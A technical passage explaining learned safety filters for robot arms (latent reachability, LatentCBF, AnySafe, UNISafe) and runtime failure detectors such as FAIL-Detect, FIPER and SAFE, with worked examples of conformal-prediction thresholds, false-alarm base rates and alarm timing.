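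The minimum scores a trajectory by its worst moment, and the maximum gives the score when the robot takes the best available action at every step. A negative value means that failure has happened or that no action can now prevent it.

Take a bag with three possible states and a hand with two possible actions.

| State | $\ell$ | Next state if the hand stops | Next state if the hand pulls | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
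| Level | +1 | Level | Tilted | +1 |
| Tilted, sweets sliding | +1 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |

The tilted bag has not spilled, so $\ell$ is +1. But both actions lead to a spill, so its value is $\min\{+1, \max(-1,-1)\} = -1$. The level bag has a value of +1 because the hand can stop. If the control policy proposes to pull, the filter looks up the value of the predicted next state, gets −1 and stops the hand. A filter that checked only $\ell$ would allow the pull, after which neither action could prevent the spill.

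Real latent states are far too numerous for a table, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm approximates $V$ by trial and error inside the world model. To make the calculation settle on one answer, it uses a discount factor $\eta$ slightly below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\eta)\,\ell(z) + \eta \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(f(z,a))\Big\}$$

With the numbers from the table, a state $n$ steps before an unavoidable spill then has the value $1 - 2\eta^n$ instead of −1. If $\eta$ were 0.9, the value would be positive seven or more steps before the spill. At 15 commands per second, the filter would miss any danger more than about half a second ahead, so $\eta$ has to be very close to 1.

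### A filter that learned from spilled sweets

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter for a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 runs. In 1,000, the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling any Skittles, and in the other 150 it spilled some. People then labelled the images that showed a failure. The world model predicts features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, and the classifier and value function use the same features.

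The filter predicts the result of the nominal action fifteen times a second. If the predicted state has a value above 0.3, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup control policy, trained only to keep the value high, chooses the action for that step. The backup learned to rescue a tilting bag inside the world model, without demonstrations of the rescue.

In a simulated task, the value function gave earlier warning than the classifier. The arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red blocks over, though it could touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when the blocks were down, while the value turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised safe completion from 64% to 80%.

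For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues needed a control policy that spilled often. They sealed a bag from the inside, recorded 100 demonstrations of a person lifting it by the closed end, and trained the policy on them. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out. A well-trained control policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

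These figures count only runs in which the gripper grasped the bag. They also do not measure how often the filtered robot finished the job, which turned out to be a problem.

### Late and abrupt corrections

People label each image as a failure or not, because they can't reliably put a number on how close a bag is to spilling. A classifier trained on these labels learns to output a high number for everything before the spill and a low number for everything after it. The value function has the same abrupt drop, so a gentle slide along the table and a sharp tug can both score close to +1 until it is almost too late to prevent a spill. The filter therefore has no basis for making a small correction early, and it passes the nominal action unchanged until it replaces it entirely.

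Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) changed the training in two ways to allow gentler corrections, in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. The first change smooths the margin without more human labels. It blends a safe latent state with a failed one in random proportions and penalises the classifier if its output changes too steeply at the blended state. In a simulated car, this cut the largest jump in the margin by 86% with no loss of accuracy.

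The new method also changes the training data for the value function, taking half the runs from the backup control policy and half from a control policy that is doing the task. The original method learns mainly from the backup's actions, and a cautious backup may never grasp the bag. The value function is then least reliable for the actions that a robot doing the task proposes.

The result, LatentCBF, applies a barrier condition to the learned values. If $Q(z,a)$ is the value after taking action $a$, the filter requires, apart from a small allowance for error,

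$$Q(z,a) \ge \kappa\, \max_{a'} Q(z,a')$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. An action may give up part of the available safety but not all of it. A quadratic program can't solve this, because a neural network is not linear in the action. The filter instead samples up to 7,600 actions, discards those that fail the condition and picks the one nearest to the nominal action. This takes about 10 milliseconds.

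The researchers tested it on the Skittles task with 20 runs from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the backup | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition, classifier not smoothed | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled in every run where it would otherwise have spilled. LatentCBF guided the hand to a better grasp in most of these cases, although the robot still stalled in 60% of runs from one starting position. Nakamura and colleagues attribute these stalls to corrections that left the arm in positions unlike those in the control policy's training data, the same problem that InteR-VLA's varied demonstrations address. Sixty runs without a spill do not rule out a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

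Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. They prove that the steepness of the value function has an upper limit proportional to the steepness of the margin, and conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin. But the upper limit shows only that smoothing the margin can help, not that it is necessary. The proof also requires $\eta L < 1$, where $L$ measures how fast two nearly identical states can move apart. With $\eta$ close to 1, such states can hardly move apart, but in a toppling stack a tiny difference quickly becomes a large one.

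### Constraints given as an image

A filter trained on spills protects only against spills, so somebody has to train a new value function if the owner wants the robot to avoid something else. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, September 2025) lets the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome while the robot is in use.

AnySafe encodes the constraint image as a latent state $z_c$ and treats the current state as a failure if it is too similar to $z_c$. Raw similarity between latent states reflects everything in the image, so the system first passes both states through a small network that keeps only the features relevant to the failure. Training uses random images from the recordings as constraints, which produces a single value function $V(z; z_c)$ that works for many constraints. A set of labelled image pairs determines the similarity threshold, so a user can make the forbidden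 region larger or smaller without retraining.

In a car simulation with 50 constraint images, AnySafe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states, was 94.2%. A filter trained for one fixed constraint scored 96.5% on that constraint, so accepting different constraints reduced accuracy only slightly. Without the extra network, AnySafe scored 75.5%. Its threshold also worked as intended. When the researchers calibrated it for a radius of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

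The researchers also tested the filter on a Franka arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The constraint image showed chocolates in a place where the user didn't want them. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards such places, and the chocolates were apparently inside the forbidden distance in less than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, missed a forbidden region that lay between two of the regions they were trained for.

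The arm's similarity network learned from the positions of the objects in the image, so "similar" in this experiment means "in about the same place". The user can choose a new place, but using a picture of a torn packet as a constraint would require new labels that describe tearing. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claim to constraint images from the world model's training data.

### Constraints given in words

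*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) specifies the constraint with a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", instead of a picture. The vision-language part of π0.5 takes the camera images, the arm's position and the sentence, and the filter averages its output into one list of 2,048 numbers. A value function learns from that list which actions would break the constraint. The filter samples some actions from its backup policy and others close to the nominal action. Among those it scores as safe, it executes the one nearest to the nominal action.

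The August 2026 paper reports only simulation tests, with 50 scenes per task. One version of the filter received images and a sentence, and another received exact object positions and a code for the constraint.

| Task and measure | No filter | Images and sentence | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Placing a block: task completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
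| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% | 82% |

The filter worked best at enforcing the order of blocks. The unfiltered score on that task is zero by design, because the nominal controller always reached for the wrong block first. In the wiping task, the filter prevented few collisions and stopped the robot from doing almost all of the wiping. Giving the filter exact positions helped less than one might expect, and in the placing task it left the collision rate unchanged. Poor vision therefore can't explain all of the errors, and the learned value function must cause many of them.

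The filter does respond to the sentence. When a controller steered the arm towards an object that the sentence named, the arm touched it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for an unnamed object. For objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

These constraints are still geometric, because the simulator identified each failure by calculating a distance. Extending the method to spills would require something that can tell from an image whether any described failure has occurred. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models for this job on 500 images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the acceptable scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. The study did not include its successor, ER 2, which did much better than ER 1.6 in Google DeepMind's own safety tests.

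### When the world model is wrong

Every filter trained inside a world model can fail in situations outside the model's training data, because the model may wrongly predict that they are safe. The original Skittles filter prevented a spill when the researchers swapped the red bag for a green or purple one, or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In one case it began to override the motion but could not stop the spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the vision model recognised the new bag as a bag of sweets, while the world model still predicted that it would move like a soft one.

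Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give a clearer example from a simulated car. The recordings never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model was used to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped out to a safe spot. A value function trained on such predictions rates the forbidden region as safe. The filter has to check the predicted step to the safe spot, because the spot itself looks ordinary and a check for unusual states would miss the error.

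Their filter, UNISafe, does this with several small networks, five in the manipulation tasks. Each learns to predict the next latent state from the same recordings but starts from different random weights. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree where there is little. If $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is, their disagreement is

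$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The subtraction matters because some outcomes are unpredictable however much data there is. If a block may fall either way, every network predicts a wide spread of outcomes, so both terms are large and $u$ stays small. The value of $u$ becomes large only when the networks' predictions differ.

UNISafe then treats high disagreement as a failure, with the same standing as a fallen tower:

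$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ c\,(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable disagreement and $c$ is a positive constant. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the filter also avoids states from which every action leads somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that a stiff tilted bag will settle back to level. The ordinary filter would give the tilted bag a value of +1 and allow the pull. If the networks disagree about what follows from the tilted state, whatever the hand does, UNISafe gives it a negative value and stops the hand while the bag is still level.

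The researchers tested this with the game Jenga, in which the arm pulls a block out of a tower and places it on top. They trained on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in a collapse. Then they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

UNISafe helps less as the world model learns more. In a car simulation with no unsafe runs in the training data, the ordinary filter's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 84%. With 500 or more random runs added, both scored 97%.

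### The cost in caution

A simulated task measures whether the robot could still play, which the Jenga replays don't because each recording was a failure to begin with. The arm had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The researchers tried two control policies, one trained by trial and error (Dreamer) and one trained on demonstrations (Diffusion Policy).

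| Control policy and filter | Failed | Completed safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, none | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Dreamer, ordinary latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Dreamer, UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, none | 44% | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, ordinary latent filter | 51% | 42% | 7% | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, UNISafe | 15% | 57% | 28% | 38% |

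UNISafe overrode more than a third of all actions. With Diffusion Policy, it also left 28% of runs unfinished, seven times as many as without a filter. The ordinary filter did worse than no filter with this policy, possibly because the world model's data came from Dreamer. A backup control policy that acts on bad predictions can steer the arm into a failure that would not otherwise have happened.

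With a better measure of uncertainty, the filter overrides fewer actions and leaves fewer runs unfinished. With Dreamer, a filter that used total spread instead of disagreement overrode 51% of actions and left 28% of runs unfinished, yet reduced failures only from 20% to 18%.

If even the backup's action leads to an unfamiliar situation, UNISafe halts the robot and asks for help. In the Jenga set-up, the arm kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Seo and colleagues report these as demonstrations and give no rate of missed or needless halts.

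The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they learn from the same recordings. They all receive the latent state from the world model's encoder, so if the encoder represents a stiff bag almost exactly like a soft one, they are unlikely to disagree. This may be the case with the M&M's bags. UNISafe's published tests used a car, blocks and Jenga, so they don't show whether it is.

### What remains of the guarantee

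When the dynamics and value function are exact, reachability gives as strong a guarantee as an analytic barrier function. The robot can avoid failure indefinitely from any state with a positive value. A latent filter replaces the state, the dynamics, the definition of failure and the value function with learned approximations, and an error in any of them can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore claim no formal assurance for their implementation. They add that even a perfectly computed value function would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

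Two narrower guarantees remain, both from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold using examples kept out of training. AnySafe's guarantee covers its similarity measure. With the settings for the sweeping task, the threshold should match at least 90% of new image pairs that the user would class as the same failure. But at runtime, the filter applies this threshold to the value function, whose errors the guarantee doesn't cover.

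UNISafe's guarantee limits false alarms. With the Jenga settings, at least 90% of new runs like those in the training data should have no more than a tenth of their steps flagged as unfamiliar. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the researchers calibrated on only 30 runs. By their formula, a set that small has about a 4% chance of producing a threshold that more than 20% of familiar runs would exceed.

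No matching limit exists for misses, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a robot has never encountered. Both guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and this assumption fails if someone hands the robot a stiffer bag than the ones in that data.

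## Detecting that a control policy is failing

A robot can respect every limit that an action filter enforces and still fail at its task. A robot asked to bring someone a glass may close its gripper just beside the glass, cross the kitchen and hold out an empty gripper. The filter wouldn't intervene, because the robot hasn't hit or spilled anything. A failure detector is a runtime monitor meant to catch such runs. It calculates a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

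### What an alarm may indicate

An alarm may mean that the robot's observations are unlike those in its training, that its control policy is proposing uncertain or inconsistent actions, or that the task is going wrong. Operators mostly care about the task going wrong, but this may be recognisable only after the robot has, for example, dropped a glass. Many detectors therefore use unfamiliar observations or uncertain actions as early signs.

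None of these events implies the others. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot trained only with white and grey towels had to wipe up a spill with a green one. One control policy still finished the job in 38 of 50 runs and another in 26. The new colour also need not make the proposed movements less certain if the control policy grasps all towels the same way.

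Uncertain actions can also occur in a familiar scene where nothing is wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which an arm stacks three blocks in any of six acceptable arrangements. A control policy that has learned several of these arrangements may propose a different block each time, and any of them will work.

Conversely, a task can fail without either warning sign. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) describes control policies that confidently put an object in the wrong place, or stall while repeating almost the same command.

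### Four ways to calculate a score

A detector can measure how unfamiliar an observation is by using its embedding, the list of numbers that the control policy's encoder produces from the camera images. A method called PCA-kmeans groups the embeddings from successful runs into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre.

Random network distillation uses two neural networks instead. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on observations $O$ from successful runs. The score is the gap between them:

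$$s(O) = \|f(O) - g(O)\|$$

The gap is small for observations like those in training and usually larger for others, because $f$ learned to match $g$ only on the training observations. A third method, logpZO, trains a network to turn familiar observations into random noise. The network tends to turn an unfamiliar observation into noise with unusually large values, and the score is the sum of their squares.

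A second kind of score measures disagreement among sampled actions. Many control policies, like π0.5, start each action chunk from random numbers, so the same images can produce different chunks. Suppose a program samples 32 chunks, and half pass to the left of a vase and half to the right. Their variance is large, although every path is sensible. Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy. They divide the space around the hand into cells, count the share $p_c$ of samples in each cell, and calculate

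$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Two equally full cells give an entropy of 1 bit. If the 32 samples were spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy would be 3 bits, which suggests that the control policy has no clear plan. The final score is the sum of the entropies for every action in the chunk.

Agia and colleagues compare successive chunks instead. If a policy predicts 16 actions per chunk and executes eight, the last eight predictions overlap with the first eight of the next chunk. Their method, STAC, samples many chunks at both prediction times and measures how far the two sets differ over the overlap. It sums these differences from the start of the run, so constant slight jitter eventually raises an alarm. A later account, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents the link between large differences and failure as a hypothesis. A good decision can also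 look inconsistent, because the samples are split between the two sides of the vase before the arm commits to one, and all take that side afterwards.

Neither score detects a control policy that is consistently wrong. To catch such failures, Agia and colleagues give a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model generates written reasoning about the robot's progress and outputs "ok" or "failure". Their full system, Sentinel, runs this check alongside STAC and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. It detected over 97% of the failures in their tests, 18% more than either part alone.

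A robot that stops on either alarm also stops for the false alarms of both parts. Engineers can limit STAC's false alarms by adjusting its threshold, but the other part outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a similar monitor as a baseline and describes its decisions as uncalibrated.

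### Deriving the threshold

UNISafe limits its false alarms with conformal prediction, and failure detectors can do the same. For each of $N$ successful calibration runs kept out of training, the split version of the method keeps only the highest score the run ever reached, and then sorts these maxima from smallest to largest:

$$s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \cdots \le s_{(N)}$$

A new successful run will have a maximum of its own, $s_{N+1}$. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every order of the $N+1$ runs is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $N+1$. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, express this, for scores without ties, as

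$$\Pr\big(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{N+1}$$

To keep the false alarm rate at or below $\epsilon$, the right-hand side must be at least $1-\epsilon$. The smallest rank that achieves this is

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new successful run has a 5 in 100 chance of exceeding it. Because each score is the maximum over a whole run, this is the chance of any false alarm during the run.

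The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it needs enough runs. With 19 runs, as in the surgical study, $k$ is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their real-robot tasks, so a 5% target would require the 11th smallest score, which does not exist. The lowest false alarm rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes its threshold directly from the calibration scores without the finite-sample correction, so it treats its stated error level as approximate.

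As with UNISafe, the limit holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs, about one set in 40 will give a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 10%.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) cautions that data from real robots are correlated over time and therefore not exchangeable. Correlation within a run is harmless here because each run contributes a single score, but correlation between runs can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if all the calibration runs took place on one sunny afternoon, a run on a dark morning is not exchangeable with them.

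### No guarantee about missed failures

The derivation uses only successful runs, so it doesn't show what share of failures the detector will catch. A program that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs would satisfy the same 5% guarantee, but it would catch only 5% of failures.

Feldman and colleagues guarantee the miss rate instead, by applying the rank argument to failures. A person watches recorded runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. For each new state, the detector subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest stopping point, and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold. The method sets the threshold so that a chosen share of future failures should fall below it.

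The detector was tested on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly through a gate using a camera. An annotator watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The researchers repeatedly fitted the detector to 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, and its average miss rate on the remaining flights stayed within the chosen limit at every setting. The false alarm rate has no such limit and depends on how well the detector's distance measure separates safe states from unsafe ones.

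Failures are also harder to collect. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4%. A robot that fails in 2% of its tasks would need about 1,250 runs to produce 25 failures, but only about 100 to produce 99 successes. Simulation makes failures easier to collect, provided the simulated failures resemble real ones.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to allow for the highest scores in a normal run. Suppose a detector's score averages 2 while the arm reaches for a glass and 6 while the gripper closes. A constant threshold of 8 would miss a score of 5 during the reach, even though that is two and a half times the average for that movement.

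Xu and colleagues use a threshold that follows the normal course of the task. They divide the calibration runs into two groups and calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ from the first group. For each run in the second group, they find its largest deviation from this average, scaled by a function $w_t$ that allows more room at times when scores normally vary more. A quantile of these deviations gives a width $b$, and the threshold is

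$$\eta_t = \mu_t + b\,w_t$$

If $b$ is 2 and $w_t$ is always 1, the threshold in the example is 4 during the reach and 8 during the grasp, so the score of 5 now raises an alarm. Each run again contributes one number, so the limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold to monitor VLA models.

The disadvantage is that the threshold is set for events to happen at particular times. If the gripper misses the glass and succeeds on its second attempt, the high scores from the grasp come after the threshold has dropped, and the detector may flag a successful run.

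Setting a separate threshold for each step, with a 5% false alarm rate, is simpler but doesn't guarantee that rate for the whole run. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Correlation between steps lowers this chance.

### FAIL-Detect

FAIL-Detect, a detector that Xu and colleagues published in March 2025, learns only from successful runs. They compared several scores on four simulated tasks: placing a square nut on a peg, putting a can in a bin, assembling a frame with a tool, and passing a hammer between two arms. In some runs, they raised the camera 10 cm partway through. They also tested two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill, on a pair of Franka arms.

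Balanced accuracy over failed and successful runs was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures average the accuracy of the best-performing failure score in each setting, chosen after the results were known. An engineer who had to pick one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation.

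Most of the simulated tests used several hundred successful runs for calibration and at least 1,000 for evaluation, while the real-robot tasks had about 17 to 30 for calibration and 20 to 50 for evaluation. Most of the scores produced many more false alarms when conditions on the real robot changed but the threshold stayed the same.

In the examples Xu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm coincides with a visible event, such as a nut slipping out of the gripper or a hammer falling between the arms. This makes the alarms easy to interpret, but the detector recognised these failures as they happened rather than predicting them.

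### FIPER

FIPER, which Römer and colleagues presented in October 2025, aims to give earlier warning. It combines random network distillation on the observations with the entropy of the sampled actions, and raises an alarm only when both scores are too high. An unfamiliar object such as a green towel should therefore not trigger it alone, and neither should a free choice between several blocks. The rule also means that if each score has a guaranteed false alarm rate of at most 5%, so does the combination.

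The tests covered three tasks in simulation (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). The researchers changed block sizes, target positions and the starting position of the rope or chair to cause more failures. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Alarm time is measured from the start of a run, as a share of the maximum permitted run time.

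| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 61% | 9% |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 69% | 35% |
| Random network distillation on actions | 43% | 20% | 62% | 34% |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 68% | 42% |
| FIPER, observations only | 89% | 55% | 67% | 18% |
| FIPER, actions only | 92% | 44% | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, both | 92% | 35% | 78% | 30% |

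Requiring both signs reduced false alarms without missing more failures than the action score alone. FIPER had the best average accuracy, though PCA-kmeans did slightly better at stacking and logpZO at sorting. FIPER's best result, 96% for the chair, comes from only 20 test runs.

The 35% false alarm rate in the table results from setting a separate threshold for each step, a method the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With a time-varying threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER's false alarm rate fell to 16%, but it caught only 72% of failures and its alarms came, on average, at 47% of the longest run's length. Even 16% is above the targets of 1 to 10%, mainly because many of the test runs were under changed conditions. For every detector, the researchers also chose the type of threshold and the number of steps to add up using the test results, so all the scores in the table are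 somewhat optimistic.

Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for adding up its score from the start of the run, because failed runs last longer and their totals eventually pass a constant threshold whatever went wrong. FIPER adds up only recent scores, but the windows they selected cover 25 and 50 steps, and the longest run in the chair task had 22 steps. In that task, FIPER's scores were therefore also totals from the start of the run. Its thresholds varied over time, however, which prevents long runs from triggering an alarm merely because they are long.

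### How many alarms are real

Tests of failure detectors deliberately include many failures. In daily use, failures should be rare, like the harmful requests in the comparison of RoboSafe and ThinkSafe, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones.

Suppose a household robot carries out 200 tasks and fails in 2% of them. Its detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks.

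- Of the 4 failures, it catches about 3.
- Of the 196 successes, it flags about 10.

About 3 of the 13 alarms are real, or roughly one in four. If half of the 200 tasks had failed, as happens in some test sets, the same detector would have raised 80 real alarms and 5 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would have been real.

If 2% of tasks fail, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half of the alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 61 successful calibration runs, and the higher alarm threshold it requires would also miss more failures. At the detection and false alarm rates in the table, FIPER would raise about 72 alarms in the 200 tasks, of which 4 would be real. This estimate is pessimistic for a familiar kitchen because changed conditions contributed to FIPER's false alarms.

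Whether three false alarms for every real one are acceptable depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed failures. Römer and colleagues contrast robotic surgery, where an early warning may justify more false alarms, with logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless but a person has to check every alarm. In a home, a false alarm that makes the robot pause for a second does little harm. But if each alarm calls the owner in from the garden, the owner may start ignoring them after ten false alarms in 200 tasks.

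### How early an alarm must come

If the first sign of trouble appears $t_{\text{lead}}$ seconds before the harm, an alarm can prevent the harm only if

$$t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{lead}}$$

where $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the delay until the detector next checks, $t_{\text{compute}}$ is the time it takes to calculate the score, and $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time the robot needs to reach a safe state.

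A robot arm may have only 1.5 seconds between a glass starting to slip and the glass falling. If the failure detector runs only when the control policy generates a new chunk of actions, every half second, it may have to wait 0.5 seconds to start. On one simulated task, Xu and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per step for the detector logpZO and 1.45 seconds for another, STAC, which needed 256 sampled chunks each time. If the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to lower the glass onto the counter, logpZO leaves more than half a second to spare, but STAC finishes after the glass has fallen. GPT-4o, the vision-language model in Sentinel, took 14 seconds on average to respond in 2024. That is fast enough for a robot that has stalled in front of a cupboard, the kind of failure Agia and colleagues use it for.

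How early a monitor raises an alarm depends on the type of threshold as well as the speed of the calculation. In the simulated nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average. STAC raised its alarms at step 352 on average with its original constant threshold, and at step 119 with a threshold that varied over time. However, the varying threshold made STAC less accurate in three of the eight settings tested.

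Published alarm times can be misleading about how much time remains. In FIPER's chair task, the average alarm came at 27% of the longest permitted run of 22 steps, or about the sixth step, but the average run lasted only eight steps. A useless detector can also have an early average alarm time. In the same task, PCA-kmeans flagged every run at the very start, whether or not the run succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that detectors that flag everything immediately, or flag hardly anything, can achieve a low detection time.

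The surgical study measures the time from the marked onset of a failure to the completed alarm, including computation. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it omits the time between onset and harm, which depends on the task. A glass may fall within a second of slipping, while a pan left on a hot stove may take minutes to catch fire.

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but uses up some of the available time. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reads a control policy's internal states and raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold. Feldman and colleagues gain time by having their detector recognise an earlier event. Their annotator can stop a run as soon as a collision looks imminent, or the engineer can mark a state several steps before each failure. The guarantee then applies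 to an alarm no later than that earlier point, but safe and unsafe states look more alike there, so false alarms are likely to increase. How much earlier the point should be depends on the fallback, since stopping an empty hand takes less time than putting down a hot pan.

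## Failure detectors under distribution shift

Split conformal prediction can limit a failure detector's false alarms to 5% of successful runs only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. If an engineer calibrates the detector in a bright kitchen and the owner then uses the robot in the evening, dim camera images may raise the detector's score even when the robot succeeds. More than 5% of successful evening runs may then score above the alarm threshold.

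### How far the guarantee can slip

How much the false alarm rate can rise depends on how different the new conditions are. One measure of this is the total variation distance between two probability distributions with densities $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A false alarm is one such event, so if the distance between the distributions of successful runs in calibration and in deployment is at most 0.2, a false alarm rate of 5% in calibration can rise to at most 25% in deployment.

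A simple case comes close to that limit. Suppose four in five successful runs take place in the same light as the calibration runs, and the rest in near darkness, where the detector always raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is then $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 24\%$.

Misses can increase in the same way. If a detector missed 20% of failures in tests, and the failures in deployment differ from the test failures by 0.2, it may miss up to 40%. The 20% was itself only a measurement, not a guaranteed limit.

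Distribution shift can also make a detector's scores worse at separating failed runs from successful ones. If dim light adds the same amount to every score, raising the threshold repairs the detector, because failed runs still score higher than successful ones. But if dim light makes failed and successful runs score alike, no threshold will help. Researchers measure the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a detector can have a high AUROC in new conditions and still raise far too many alarms.

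### SAFE: reading the control policy's internal state

A household robot will often get instructions for which nobody has recorded calibration runs. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a single detector on many tasks and tested it on others. At each step, the detector takes as input the list of numbers in the VLA model's last layer, before the model converts it into an action. The researchers chose this layer because, in a simulated test, the lists from failing runs resembled each other even when the tasks were different.

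A small neural network $g$ turns each list $e_\tau$ into one number, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Another version uses an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps. Unlike FAIL-Detect and FIPER, SAFE needs failed runs for training, but a person only has to label each run as a success or failure, not mark when it went wrong. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step.

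Like STAC's, this running total tends to be higher for longer runs. The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so successful runs tend to be shorter. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

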